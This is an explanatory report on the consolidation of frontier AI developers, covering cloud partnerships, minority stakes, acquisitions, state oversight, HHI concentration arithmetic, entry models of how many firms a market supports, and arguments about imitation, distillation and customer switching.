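# Consolidation of AI Developers: Cloud Partnerships, Acquisitions and State-Backed Projects

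## What consolidation means and who develops frontier AI

Consolidation of AI developers is a fall in the number of organisations that decide independently how to build and release the most capable AI systems. It can happen through contracts, investments, acquisitions, mergers or state control. As of December 2026, several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are frontier developers, meaning they train models at or near the highest level of capability. They compete hard with one another, but it is unclear how long that will last, or whether a field that starts with many roughly equal developers will still have many later.

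If one company, investor or government came to own or direct most AI developers, an automated economy would depend on its decisions, even if customers still saw many brand names. The view that automating the whole economy would spread power assumes that nobody gains this much control. On that view, many firms and states would each have capable systems, and none could dictate to the rest. A world in which several independent actors hold comparable AI capability is called multipolar.

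The legal scholar Tim Wu described a recurring cycle in which information industries such as radio begin with a burst of invention and end under monopolies. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) use Wu's cycle to warn that AI is heading the same way. They propose sending each query to whichever of many specialised models suits it best, and several of them work for Martian, a company with a commercial interest in that approach. Wu's cases also come from communications, and AI may not follow the same pattern.

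### The developers

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, lists three American companies that began as model makers: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The list also includes technology giants that came to models later, above all Google, whose laboratory is Google DeepMind, but also Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which announced the purchase in February 2026 (O'Brien, Associated Press, 2026). xAI now uses the name SpaceXAI and released a new flagship model in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

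China has many more developers. Gul counts dozens of companies with competitive models, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University, while Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered the field only in June 2026. Gul sees this spread as a national strength because one or two failures would not push China off the frontier. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral, in Paris.

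How many of these companies count as frontier developers depends on how loosely one reads "at or near". Gul considers the frontier largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, calls it a three-lab race between the same companies, with Anthropic ahead on a composite index of model tests and Google ahead on a ranking of the answers that people prefer. Benaich invests in AI companies and Gul was writing commentary, but they reach the same count independently. A looser standard would include xAI, Meta, the strongest Chinese laboratories and perhaps Mistral. Gul's figure of dozens needs more care, because some of those companies lead in only one category. ByteDance, for example, makes one of the most capable video generators, Seedance, but that alone does not put it level with the leaders in general-purpose models.

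### What the developers depend on

Every AI developer relies on companies in other layers of the industry. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numerical parameters until the model's outputs improve. This takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Developers also need compute to run the models for customers. Chip companies such as Nvidia supply the processors. Data centres house, power and cool them, and cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out the capacity. Developers use it to make models, and they or other firms turn the models into products such as chatbots and coding tools.

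AI developers can depend heavily on the lower layers. Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's stock market filing, that Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of compute. It buys from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, which gives it more room for error than a smaller laboratory has, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. The same analyst distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that has power and permits, since a developer can have plenty under contract and still run short.

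Some companies work in several layers at once. Google rents out computing power, builds models and sells products. SpaceX has moved in the same direction. It now makes more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. It also held talks with Microsoft over the summer about a similar lease, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*. Musk has warned that renting out compute might pay better than developing new AI. The number of developers may therefore fall if companies with enough chips find it more profitable to rent them to rivals than to compete, and stop trying to match those rivals.

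Most American frontier developers keep their models proprietary. They keep the trained parameters ("weights") on servers they control and sell access to customers, so they can raise the price, change the model or cut a customer off. By contrast, anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented machines. China is a major producer of open-weight models.

Open weights give other firms a base to build on. Cognition, which makes coding tools, trained its SWE-2.1 model on top of an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*. Cognition is independent in one respect, since Moonshot cannot recall a copy that someone has already downloaded. But a firm in this position relies on somebody else to pay for the next base model, and if Moonshot stopped publishing weights, it would have to find another supplier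 or train from scratch. Open-weight models therefore increase the number of firms that control a capable system much more than the number that can make one from scratch.

### Forms of consolidation, from weakest to strongest

A fully independent developer has its own owners, can get compute on acceptable terms, chooses its own research and decides when and to whom it releases a model. Each form of consolidation takes away some of this independence. The order below is approximate, since a harsh supply contract can constrain a developer more than a passive shareholder does.

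A supply contract affects only a developer's access to compute. The developer's ownership doesn't change, and it still controls its research agenda and release decisions, but the supplier can favour other customers or seek better terms at renewal. Switching suppliers is slow and expensive if the developer has committed to spending a fixed sum or has written its software for one type of chip. The developer's position is more delicate if the supplier also builds models, as Google and SpaceX do.

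When an outside company buys a minority stake in a developer, the rights attached to its shares determine how much independence the developer gives up. Fortune (2026) reported from court documents that Google held about 14% of Anthropic in mid-2026, under a contractual ceiling of 15%. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". Such shares let an investor profit from the developer without a vote in its decisions.

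Investors can also influence a company by means other than votes. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined three partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers and found that the terms included rights of consultation and control, as well as the sharing of sensitive technical and business information. According to the National Law Review, US merger policy recognises that a shareholder may be able to influence a company without a majority. Partial ownership also affects incentives, because a company that owns a seventh of its rival loses less when customers switch to that rival and so has somewhat less reason to compete for them.

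Exclusivity bars a developer from using its partner's competitors or selling through them. The developer may still own itself entirely, but it loses the ability to threaten to leave, which is its main protection against bad terms. It also loses some control over release, because customers can get the model only through the partner. FTC staff found conditions or restrictions on dealing with other companies in more than one of the partnerships they studied.

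In a licence-and-hire deal, or acqui-hire, a buyer licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. The start-up keeps its name and control of its existing products. But compute is of little use to a laboratory without researchers, and the people who would have designed the start-up's next model now work for the buyer, which directs their research.

A laboratory that is acquired gives up all four kinds of independence. The new owner sets the budget, allocates the chips, and can redirect research or hold back a release, although it may choose to leave the laboratory alone. Not every acquisition is consolidation. SpaceX's purchase of xAI combined rockets, satellites and AI in one company, which SpaceX called a "vertically-integrated innovation engine", as TechInformed reported. But the number of independent frontier developers did not change, because Musk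 already ran both companies and SpaceX was not a rival frontier developer.

A merger between two frontier developers necessarily reduces the number of developers, because two sets of owners and managers become one. Competition lawyers also use "merger" for purchases, but the narrower sense, two developers combining into a single company, is more useful here.

State control can take consolidation furthest, because a government can compel as well as buy, and can act on every developer in its territory at once. Full nationalisation means state ownership, while softer forms give the state some shares or decisive influence. A government can also take over a single kind of decision. In August 2026 the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought this could in effect slow the race.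 Under such a scheme, developers keep their owners, chips and researchers but lose the final say over release.

### How to count

"Fewer developers" can mean fewer owners, fewer research teams or fewer independent decisions. These numbers often fall together, but one can fall without the others, and the standard measure of concentration does not exactly match any of them.

That measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To compute it, take each firm's share of the market in per cent, square it, and add up the squares. The result is close to 0 for a market of many tiny firms and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. Suppose that five developers, A to E, have shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent. The index is

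900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250.

If A and B merge and keep all their customers, the new firm has 55 per cent, and the index becomes

3,025 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 3,750.

The rise of 1,500 is twice the product of the two merging firms' shares (2 × 30 × 25), and the same formula works for any pair.

US authorities treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, they presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or creates a firm with over 30 per cent of the market. The companies can rebut the presumption. The authorities lowered the thresholds in 2023 from the 2,500 and 200 in the 2010 guidelines (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The next administration's competition officials kept the 2023 version, according to the law firm Vedder.

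The invented market is therefore highly concentrated before any merger, and even a merger of its two smallest firms, D and E, would add 300 points and trigger the presumption. Any market of five or fewer firms is highly concentrated, because the index for a given number of firms is lowest when their shares are equal, and five equal firms give 2,000. If the frontier is a market of three companies, its index is at least 3,333.

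It is harder to say whether this is a market of three, since market shares would differ depending on whether they were measured by revenue, users or computing work. Xiaomi's models took nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, one marketplace for AI models, within a year of their launch, but neither Gul nor Benaich places Xiaomi among the leaders. When shares are hard to measure, the guidelines allow the authorities to count significant competitors instead.

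The table applies several of the forms above to the same five developers, one at a time.

| Event | Owners | Research teams | Who decides on releases | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | Five developers | 2,250 |
| A buys 14% of B, without votes | 5, two of them linked | 5 | Five developers | 2,250 |
| A licenses B's technology and hires its researchers | 5 | 4 | Five for existing models, four for new frontier models | 2,250, until B's customers leave |
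| A buys B and keeps both laboratories open | 4 | 5 | Four owners | 3,750 |
| A government must approve every release | 5 | 5 | Five developers, under one veto | 2,250 |

Only the outright purchase changes the index immediately. The index can also rise when no companies have combined. If A built a better model and its share grew to 60 per cent, leaving 10 per cent for each of the other four, the index would climb to 4,000, higher than after the merger, even though all five companies still made their own decisions.

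## The case that rising costs leave room for only a few developers

The main economic reason to expect few frontier developers is their cost structure. Training a model is very expensive, but its developer can then serve each additional customer very cheaply. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) concludes that the most capable models therefore tend towards natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. Water supply is a textbook case, because a second supplier would have to pay for another set of pipes under the same streets.

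A developer pays for compute, data and researchers before it makes its first sale, and this cost is the same however many people use the model. If the cost is $4 billion, it comes to $4 each for a billion customers and $40 each for a hundred million. A newcomer therefore needs a huge number of customers before it can match an established rival's price. The same model can also be used to plan a holiday or check computer code, so a developer that already serves one industry can enter another for little more than the cost of adapting its model. Economists call these savings economies of scope. Because of them, specialists in law or medicine may have to compete with general-purpose developers.

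Skilled researchers and data are also scarce. Researchers who can build frontier models take years to train, and many want to work where there is most compute, so a new laboratory has to pay a premium to hire them away. Large technology companies hold much of the private data. Developers can replace some of it with model-generated text, but generating that text takes more compute. Drawing on innovation economics, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj also expect a concentrated market, even if ideas spread easily, because established firms control the specialised infrastructure that entrants need and can ration access to it.

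Vipra and Korinek expected this concentration only at the frontier. They foresaw intense competition behind it, since smaller models need fewer chips and less insider know-how.

The frontier soon became more crowded than Korinek and Vipra had expected. In September 2023 they described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. By November 2024, when they revised the analysis in *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), 16 laboratories had models that outranked the original GPT-4. People comparing answers from the two top-ranked models preferred the leader's only about 55% of the time. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. The revised paper still argued that rising investment reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, but added that market growth increases it. The outcome therefore depends on whether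 investment or the market grows faster, and Korinek and Vipra did not know which would.

### How many firms a market can support

A simple model shows how market size and cost interact. Suppose customers spend a fixed total, S, on AI each year, and n identical firms sell the same product. Under Cournot competition, each firm decides how much to supply, and the price falls until customers buy it all.

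A firm that supplies one more unit earns the price, P, but also pushes the price down slightly on everything else it sells. If its share of sales is s, that loss comes to s × P. It therefore expands until what remains just covers the running cost of one more unit, c:

P × (1 − s) = c.

With n equal firms, s is 1/n. Running costs then take up all but 1/n of the price, so each firm has a gross margin of 1/n. It takes in revenue of S/n and keeps 1/n of that:

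gross profit per firm = S/n × 1/n = S/n².

Each firm must also pay a fixed cost, F, which here means training and the research behind it. New firms can enter profitably as long as S/n² is larger than F, so entry stops near

n = √(S/F).

If a market is worth $100 billion a year and each firm has a fixed research cost of $4 billion, the ratio is 25 and the market supports five firms, the square root of that ratio. Each has revenue of $20 billion and a gross profit of $4 billion, which exactly covers its research. A sixth firm would cut each firm's gross profit to about $2.8 billion, and all six would lose money.

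If the market grows a hundredfold to $10,000 billion and the fixed cost stays at $4 billion, the number of firms rises only tenfold, to 50. The formula contains a square root because entrants both divide the customers and reduce the margin on each sale. If the fixed cost also rises a hundredfold, to $400 billion, the number of firms stays at five.

### Why a bigger market may not bring more firms

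Fixed costs could rise with the size of the market because firms choose much of what they spend. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton distinguished costs set by technology, such as the smallest workable factory, from endogenous sunk costs. The latter are unrecoverable spending, such as research or advertising, that firms increase to beat rivals on quality. A better product earns its maker more when there are more customers to win, so a larger market justifies a larger research budget. Rivals then have to match the spending or lose customers.

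AI training fits this description closely. Developers have found "scaling laws" that predict how much a model will improve with more compute. Korinek and Vipra point out that these laws make investment decisions less uncertain. A developer that can forecast the return on a budget ten times larger has more reason to spend it.

Ford and Stern (2011) worked through a version of Sutton's model in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*. While the market is small, the number of firms grows with the square root of its size, as in the formula above. Beyond a critical size, the firms start to outspend one another on quality, and the number of firms slowly falls. In their numerical example, this change happens when the market has room for just over three firms.

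How far the number falls depends on how steeply the cost of quality rises. Suppose that the cost of reaching quality u grows in proportion to u raised to some power γ. In Sutton's model, as the market becomes very large, the number of firms settles where

n + 1/n = 2 + γ/2.

Ford and Stern set γ, which determines how steeply costs rise with quality, at 2. That leaves room for about 2.6 firms however large the market becomes. If γ is 6, nearly five survive, because a steeper cost curve makes it more expensive for any firm to outdo its rivals on quality. The scaling laws point towards several surviving AI developers rather than one, since each further gain in performance requires a multiple of the previous compute. But quality in Sutton's model means whatever customers will pay for, and a small gain in test scores could be worth a lot to them if it lets a model finish jobs that it used to fail.

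Ford and Stern also found that customers can gain while the number of firms falls, because quality improves faster than prices rise. Competition authorities therefore have less reason to be alarmed by high concentration, but the finding does not help anyone who wants many independent decision-makers.

Sutton tested his theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries, where the escalating cost was mostly advertising. His mechanism probably applies to AI better than his specific figures do.

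### What developers spend now

Estimates of a frontier model's cost vary widely because they include different expenses. The narrowest cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of such runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend held. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's data and puts the most expensive run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4.

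The fixed cost of being a frontier developer is much higher than the cost of final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to final runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Staff are an additional cost. In a 2024 study, Epoch estimated that they accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4.

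Spending has risen sharply since. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026). Both totals include the cost of running models for customers, so only part of each belongs in F.

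Revenue has grown about as fast as costs. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. That revenue more than quadrupled in 2025, which implies it was about $7 billion at the end of 2024.

The table shows the results of the entry formula for these figures, assuming that half of Anthropic's compute bill goes to research and training. Revenue includes only OpenAI and Anthropic, which understates the market size, S, and makes the results too low. Doubling S would raise each result by about 40%.

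| Fixed cost (F) | Customer spending per year (S) | √(S/F) |
|---|---|---|
| $5bn, OpenAI's research compute in 2024 | $7bn, end of 2024 | 1.2 |
| $5bn, the same | $105bn, August 2026 | 4.6 |
| $20bn, half of Anthropic's late-2026 compute bill | $105bn, August 2026 | 2.3 |
| $20bn, the same | $315bn, if revenue triples again | 4.0 |

Revenue in 2024 could support one developer, but many were competing because they were spending in anticipation of a larger market. By 2026 the market was large enough to support four or five firms at 2024 costs, but costs had risen too. You estimates that compute spending grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, close to the growth in their combined revenue. When market size (S) and fixed costs (F) rise together, the number of firms hardly changes, as expected under Sutton's theory. The evidence is thin, however, because it covers only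 two companies over three years, and Anthropic's revenue has recently grown much faster than its compute spending.

Commitments for the next few years are larger still. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports from an amended stock market filing that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030. The amount due by then averages more than $100 billion a year. If half of that were fixed cost and rivals had to match it, customers would need to spend about $450 billion a year to support three such developers and $800 billion to support four.

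Cloud providers pay a large part of the upfront cost. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre takes $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and projects more than $1 trillion for 2027. Developers' compute bills help repay this spending, so adding the two together would be double counting. A developer that rents can start without owning a data centre, but it must still pay for the capacity it has reserved if customers fail to appear.

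### One survivor or several

High fixed costs do not by themselves produce a monopoly. In the five-firm example, the industry spends $20 billion a year on research that one firm could do for $4 billion. The industry is a natural monopoly by the definition above, but five firms survive because prices stay high enough to pay for the duplicated research. Vipra and Korinek noted in a footnote that a single producer would avoid training several large models for the same tasks but would also gain substantial market power. Their broader forecast allowed for either one producer or a small number.

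Whether one developer or several survive depends largely on how hard they compete on price. In the Cournot model, each firm limits its output to protect its margin. In Bertrand competition, two firms sell identical models and keep undercutting each other until the price falls to the running cost and neither recovers what it spent on training. When fixed costs are high, this leaves room for only one firm, unless somebody covers the losses. Korinek and Vipra thought the market of November 2024 was close to Bertrand competition, with prices that barely covered running costs.

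They compared AI development with the early years of digital platforms, when many companies lost money until only one or a few survived. Network effects helped create those monopolies but are weaker in AI. People joined Facebook because their friends were there, whereas a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else signs up. Other forces remain, including customers' habits and the possibility that a leader uses its own models to speed up its research.

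Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicts that AI will become a stable oligopoly, with a few firms sharing the market for a long time. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he compared AI with cloud computing, which has "three, maybe four" players, and expected the same number in AI. He argued that very high entry costs limit a market to a few firms, whereas network effects like Facebook's produce monopolies. A newcomer with $100 billion to spend on a cloud company would also have to match the incumbents' skills, he said, and if it succeeded, it would drive down the profits that had attracted it. He cited the Cournot equilibrium to explain why margins would not fall to zero.

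Patel objected that there were already three leading firms and that they were not making a profit. Amodei answered with a hypothetical example in which a model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion the next year and costs $1 billion to run, leaving $2 billion. Meanwhile, the company spends $10 billion on the next model, so it loses money even though each model is profitable. He expects this to end when training budgets stop multiplying. They eventually must, because compute has been tripling each year and no economy can grow that fast. The stable group of three or four firms he describes would therefore come later. Until then, a developer needs either very fast revenue growth or outside capital to keep competing.

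The Cournot formula also fits Amodei's figures less well than he implied. It gives a gross margin of a third for three equal firms selling the same product, but he assumes more than half. Margins that high require customers to see the models as different from one another, and he says they do, more than they do with cloud services.

Amodei has an interest in this forecast because it reassures investors that there will be profits and regulators that there will be no monopoly. It also assumes that companies like his will survive. But it fits events since 2023 better than a prediction of monopoly does. OpenAI's early technical lead shrank quickly, and in 2026 two commentators separately counted three leading companies.

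### Where the model departs from the industry

Real developers are far from equal. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably had the most compute at the end of 2025, with Anthropic well behind OpenAI and xAI probably fifth. Inequality strengthens the cost argument in one respect. If one of the five firms in the earlier $100 billion market could run its models 20% more cheaply, perhaps because it designs its own chips, its share would rise to a third and each of the others would drop to a sixth. The weaker firms would then each make a gross profit of about $2.8 billion, below the $4 billion fixed cost. One of them would have to leave, after which the other three could just break even.

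But inequality can also keep more laboratories open than the formula allows. Google and Meta can pay for research from advertising revenue, and may do so even when the laboratory would fail as a separate company. A lead in compute may also help a firm less than the size of the lead suggests. Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI in 2025 but still overtook it in revenue in 2026.

The assumption that developers all sell the same product is harder to judge. *Up the Stack* (2026), an essay on the business of AI, describes models as largely undifferentiated and switching costs as low, which could trap developers in selling a commodity. Amodei says that Claude, GPT and Gemini differ even in the kinds of programming they do well. If he is right, more firms can survive than the formula predicts, because each can charge its own customers more. If models are largely interchangeable, competition may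 be closer to Bertrand's model and leave fewer firms. The formula's estimate of three or four firms could therefore be too low or too high.

The falling cost of matching an existing model's capabilities challenges this case more directly. The price of a given level of performance dropped more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Followers can copy published ideas, train on a leader's outputs, or learn which approaches work and skip the failed experiments. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent $141 million on research compute in a year, about one thirty-fifth of what OpenAI spent in 2024. Denain and Wu looked for signs that followers experiment less, but they consider the evidence inconclusive. MiniMax put a larger share of its research compute into final runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai did not clearly do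 so.

Defenders of the cost argument can reply that cheap imitation lowers the price of models at last year's level, while most customer spending still goes to the current best. According to Epoch, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Part of that gap may reflect lower prices and weaker demand for paid software in China, so it does not measure the value of being ahead. The reply would fail if followers' models, including open-weight ones, became good enough that customers stopped paying extra for the best. The leaders would then have less revenue to cover the same research costs. Frontier training could shrink to one or two developers, or slow down for all of them, while many firms kept selling models slightly behind the frontier.

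According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the five best-equipped developers together probably had less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. An entrant with enough money could still enter the market by renting or buying chips, as xAI did. Keeping up once costs have multiplied is harder. xAI ranked third in late 2024, but by 2026 the two commentators who counted three leaders both left it out.

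Finally, the entry formula counts only firms that can cover their costs, but investors have kept funding AI developers that don't. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's own optimistic projection for 2025, as of December that year, was a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. Anyone applying the formula mechanically would have expected the company to close, but its revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, against $8.9 billion of compute and infrastructure costs, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reported.

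Anthropic's net losses overstate its financial strain. The company reported a loss of $80.7 billion for those six months, but Blake (2026), in *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue*, traces $72.4 billion of it to non-cash accounting adjustments. Rubio-Licht attributes the next quarter's loss of $23.3 billion largely to computing costs, which is hard to reconcile with revenue of $17 billion and You's estimate of a compute bill below $10 billion. Blake reports that before its listing in November 2026, the company had raised $141.1 billion and held $112.4 billion in cash. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, judged from Anthropic's case that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

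Patient investors can postpone a shake-out for years, as they did with digital platforms, but they will stop funding developers if they no longer expect profits. The cloud companies that build the data centres have less spare cash than they did. In June 2026 Epoch projected that capital spending at the five largest would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. Developers also have to order compute well before they know what customers will buy, and Rubio-Licht notes that much of Anthropic's revenue is not covered by long-term contracts. Amodei told Patel that a company that bought compute for a boom in 2027 could go bankrupt if the boom came in 2028. A developer could therefore drop out even if the market later grew large enough to support it.

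## The case that competition keeps renewing itself

High costs may limit how many developers can compete at once, but they do not guarantee that a leader stays ahead. People who expect competition to last argue that rivals soon copy a leader's ideas, that customers can switch developers, and that some of the industry's richest companies would be worse off if one developer won. Two accounts of AI's economic effects give this view some support, although neither predicts how many developers will survive.

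### Broad automation and "normal technology"

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that, contrary to a popular view, AI will create most of its economic value by doing ordinary work rather than by speeding up research. They estimate that public and private research spending accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988. The US also spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so ordinary tasks offer AI companies a much larger market.

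Erdil and Barnett do not explicitly link their argument to concentration. If AI's most valuable use were research into AI, a developer with a small lead could use each model to build a better one and pull away from its rivals. Erdil and Barnett doubt that this loop would run far, because automated researchers would still need compute for experiments. They write that if ideas and experiments are as hard to substitute for each other as labour and capital are in US manufacturing, the gains would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient. The leader would then have to buy more chips, like its rivals. Erdil and Barnett admit that the evidence on this point is poor.

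Describing the coming automation as "diffuse" means that it will reach many occupations, regardless of who owns the models. One developer could automate work in every industry, much as one power grid can serve every factory in a region. Broad use enlarges the market, though, which helps more developers cover their costs. In *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a conversation between Erdil and Barnett, Erdil recalled predicting in 2023 that leading laboratories might take ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion or $100 billion. Within three years, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of more than $100 billion a year, though their research costs had also risen.

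In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They say the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the barrier to entry. They also call the cost of training a state-of-the-art model insignificant for states and well-funded organisations, which is hard to accept now that a leading developer may spend about $20 billion a year on research and training.

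Narayanan and Kapoor list concentration of power among AI's risks and do not trust the market to prevent it. They also noticed developers becoming less open about their research. They want governments to promote competition and open models, and to reject "nonproliferation", meaning licences, export controls and other rules that limit who can have powerful AI. Such rules would leave fewer companies selling models. A flaw in one model could then expose everything built on it, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

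### How ideas reach rivals

Some ideas spread because their inventors publish them. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a free paper. Patents rarely stop imitation in this field, as Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj explain in *Old Moats for New Models*, because much AI research is too abstract to patent and the patent office works more slowly than the laboratories. But published papers leave out a lot, such as how to choose training settings and cope with irregular data, which people learn partly by trial and error. Genetic engineering similarly spread slowly for years because newcomers had to learn the technique from its pioneers, even though the science was public.

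Engineers who change employers take this craft knowledge with them, including what they know about which approaches failed. Developers can slow this with confidentiality agreements and non-compete clauses, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most non-competes.

A rival can also learn from the finished product through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Many companies do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, a joint advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named those companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies concluded that distillation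 significantly shortened development times and cut training costs. Distillation can also be legal. The American start-up Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its own model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

Anthropic and the US government both have reasons to stress how much distillation helps Chinese rivals. Lambert is more sceptical in *How distillation is used today*. He writes that copied answers give a follower a starting point, after which it has to generate and filter more data and improve the model through extensive reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. He thinks distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 probably had no effect on Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Z.ai's GLM-5.2, given when they were made. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying innovations and training on rivals'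 outputs mainly help a laboratory with little compute catch up, and that to overtake the leaders it has to improve algorithms and data faster than they do.

Open models are catching up with closed ones faster. The time they take to match the first closed model of its kind has halved with each generation, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, and Epoch AI puts the average gap in 2026 at four months. A company that depends on distillation has its own owners and makes its own release decisions, but how fast it can improve depends partly on leading developers' research and on how well they block its accounts.

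### What happens when a supplier raises its price

Many customers use several models at once and adopt new ones quickly. Fradkin, in *Demand for LLMs* (2025), studied usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter. When Anthropic and Google released improved models in early 2025, demand for them settled within a few weeks, and users of the same app often used a mix of models. Much of OpenRouter's traffic comes from programming and role-play apps, so other customers may switch models less readily.

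*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models process) on OpenRouter, found that price had fairly little effect on overall demand. Businesses paid extra for quality on important work and sent simple tasks to cheaper models, while some models that cost almost nothing attracted few users. Rising bills may make customers more careful about spending. Fortune (2026) reported that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and Amazon's technology chief, Werner Vogels, described a shift between expensive models and cheaper open ones.

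Suppose a business sends 100,000 tasks a month to three suppliers and pays each of them $1 per task. A gets 50,000 tasks, B gets 30,000 and C gets 20,000. A then raises its price to $1.30. For 30,000 of A's tasks, B and C work equally well, so the business moves them. B and C would make more mistakes on the other 20,000, costing the business an average of 50 cents per task. Those tasks stay with A, because $1.30 is less than the $1.50 total cost of using B or C.

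The monthly bill rises from $100,000 to $106,000. Without the ability to switch, it would have been $115,000. A's revenue drops from $50,000 to $26,000. If each task costs A 40 cents to run, its gross profit falls from $30,000 to $18,000, so the price rise has backfired. It would have paid only if A had lost less than a third of its tasks:

price rise / (old margin + price rise) = 0.30 / (0.60 + 0.30) = 1/3.

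The higher a supplier's margin, the more profit it loses when a customer leaves. Running a model is cheap compared with developing it, so even a modest amount of switching can hold prices down.

Switching also costs money, because staff must rewrite instructions and test the new model. Moving 30,000 tasks saves the business $9,000 a month, so it would recover a one-off cost of $24,000 in less than three months. That cost might not be worth paying if A seemed likely to cut its price again soon. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, says companies can test their independence by asking whether they could replace the underlying model without losing the knowledge they have built on top of it. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of "a small number of AI systems"* points out that Microsoft itself tries to keep businesses tied to its own cloud and tools.

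### Specialists and breakaway laboratories

A developer that trails overall can still be the best choice for particular work. According to the commentator scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat every rival at designing attractive web pages and was at the frontier in optimising code for AI chips. Narayanan and Kapoor give a more general reason to expect specialists. Organisations leave much of what they know unwritten, and privacy concerns make them reluctant to share data with AI companies, so developers may have to refine complex products separately in each industry, or even inside each customer's organisation. That favours companies that know one industry well. But most of them can build on someone else's general-purpose model, so specialisation adds many more product makers than frontier developers.

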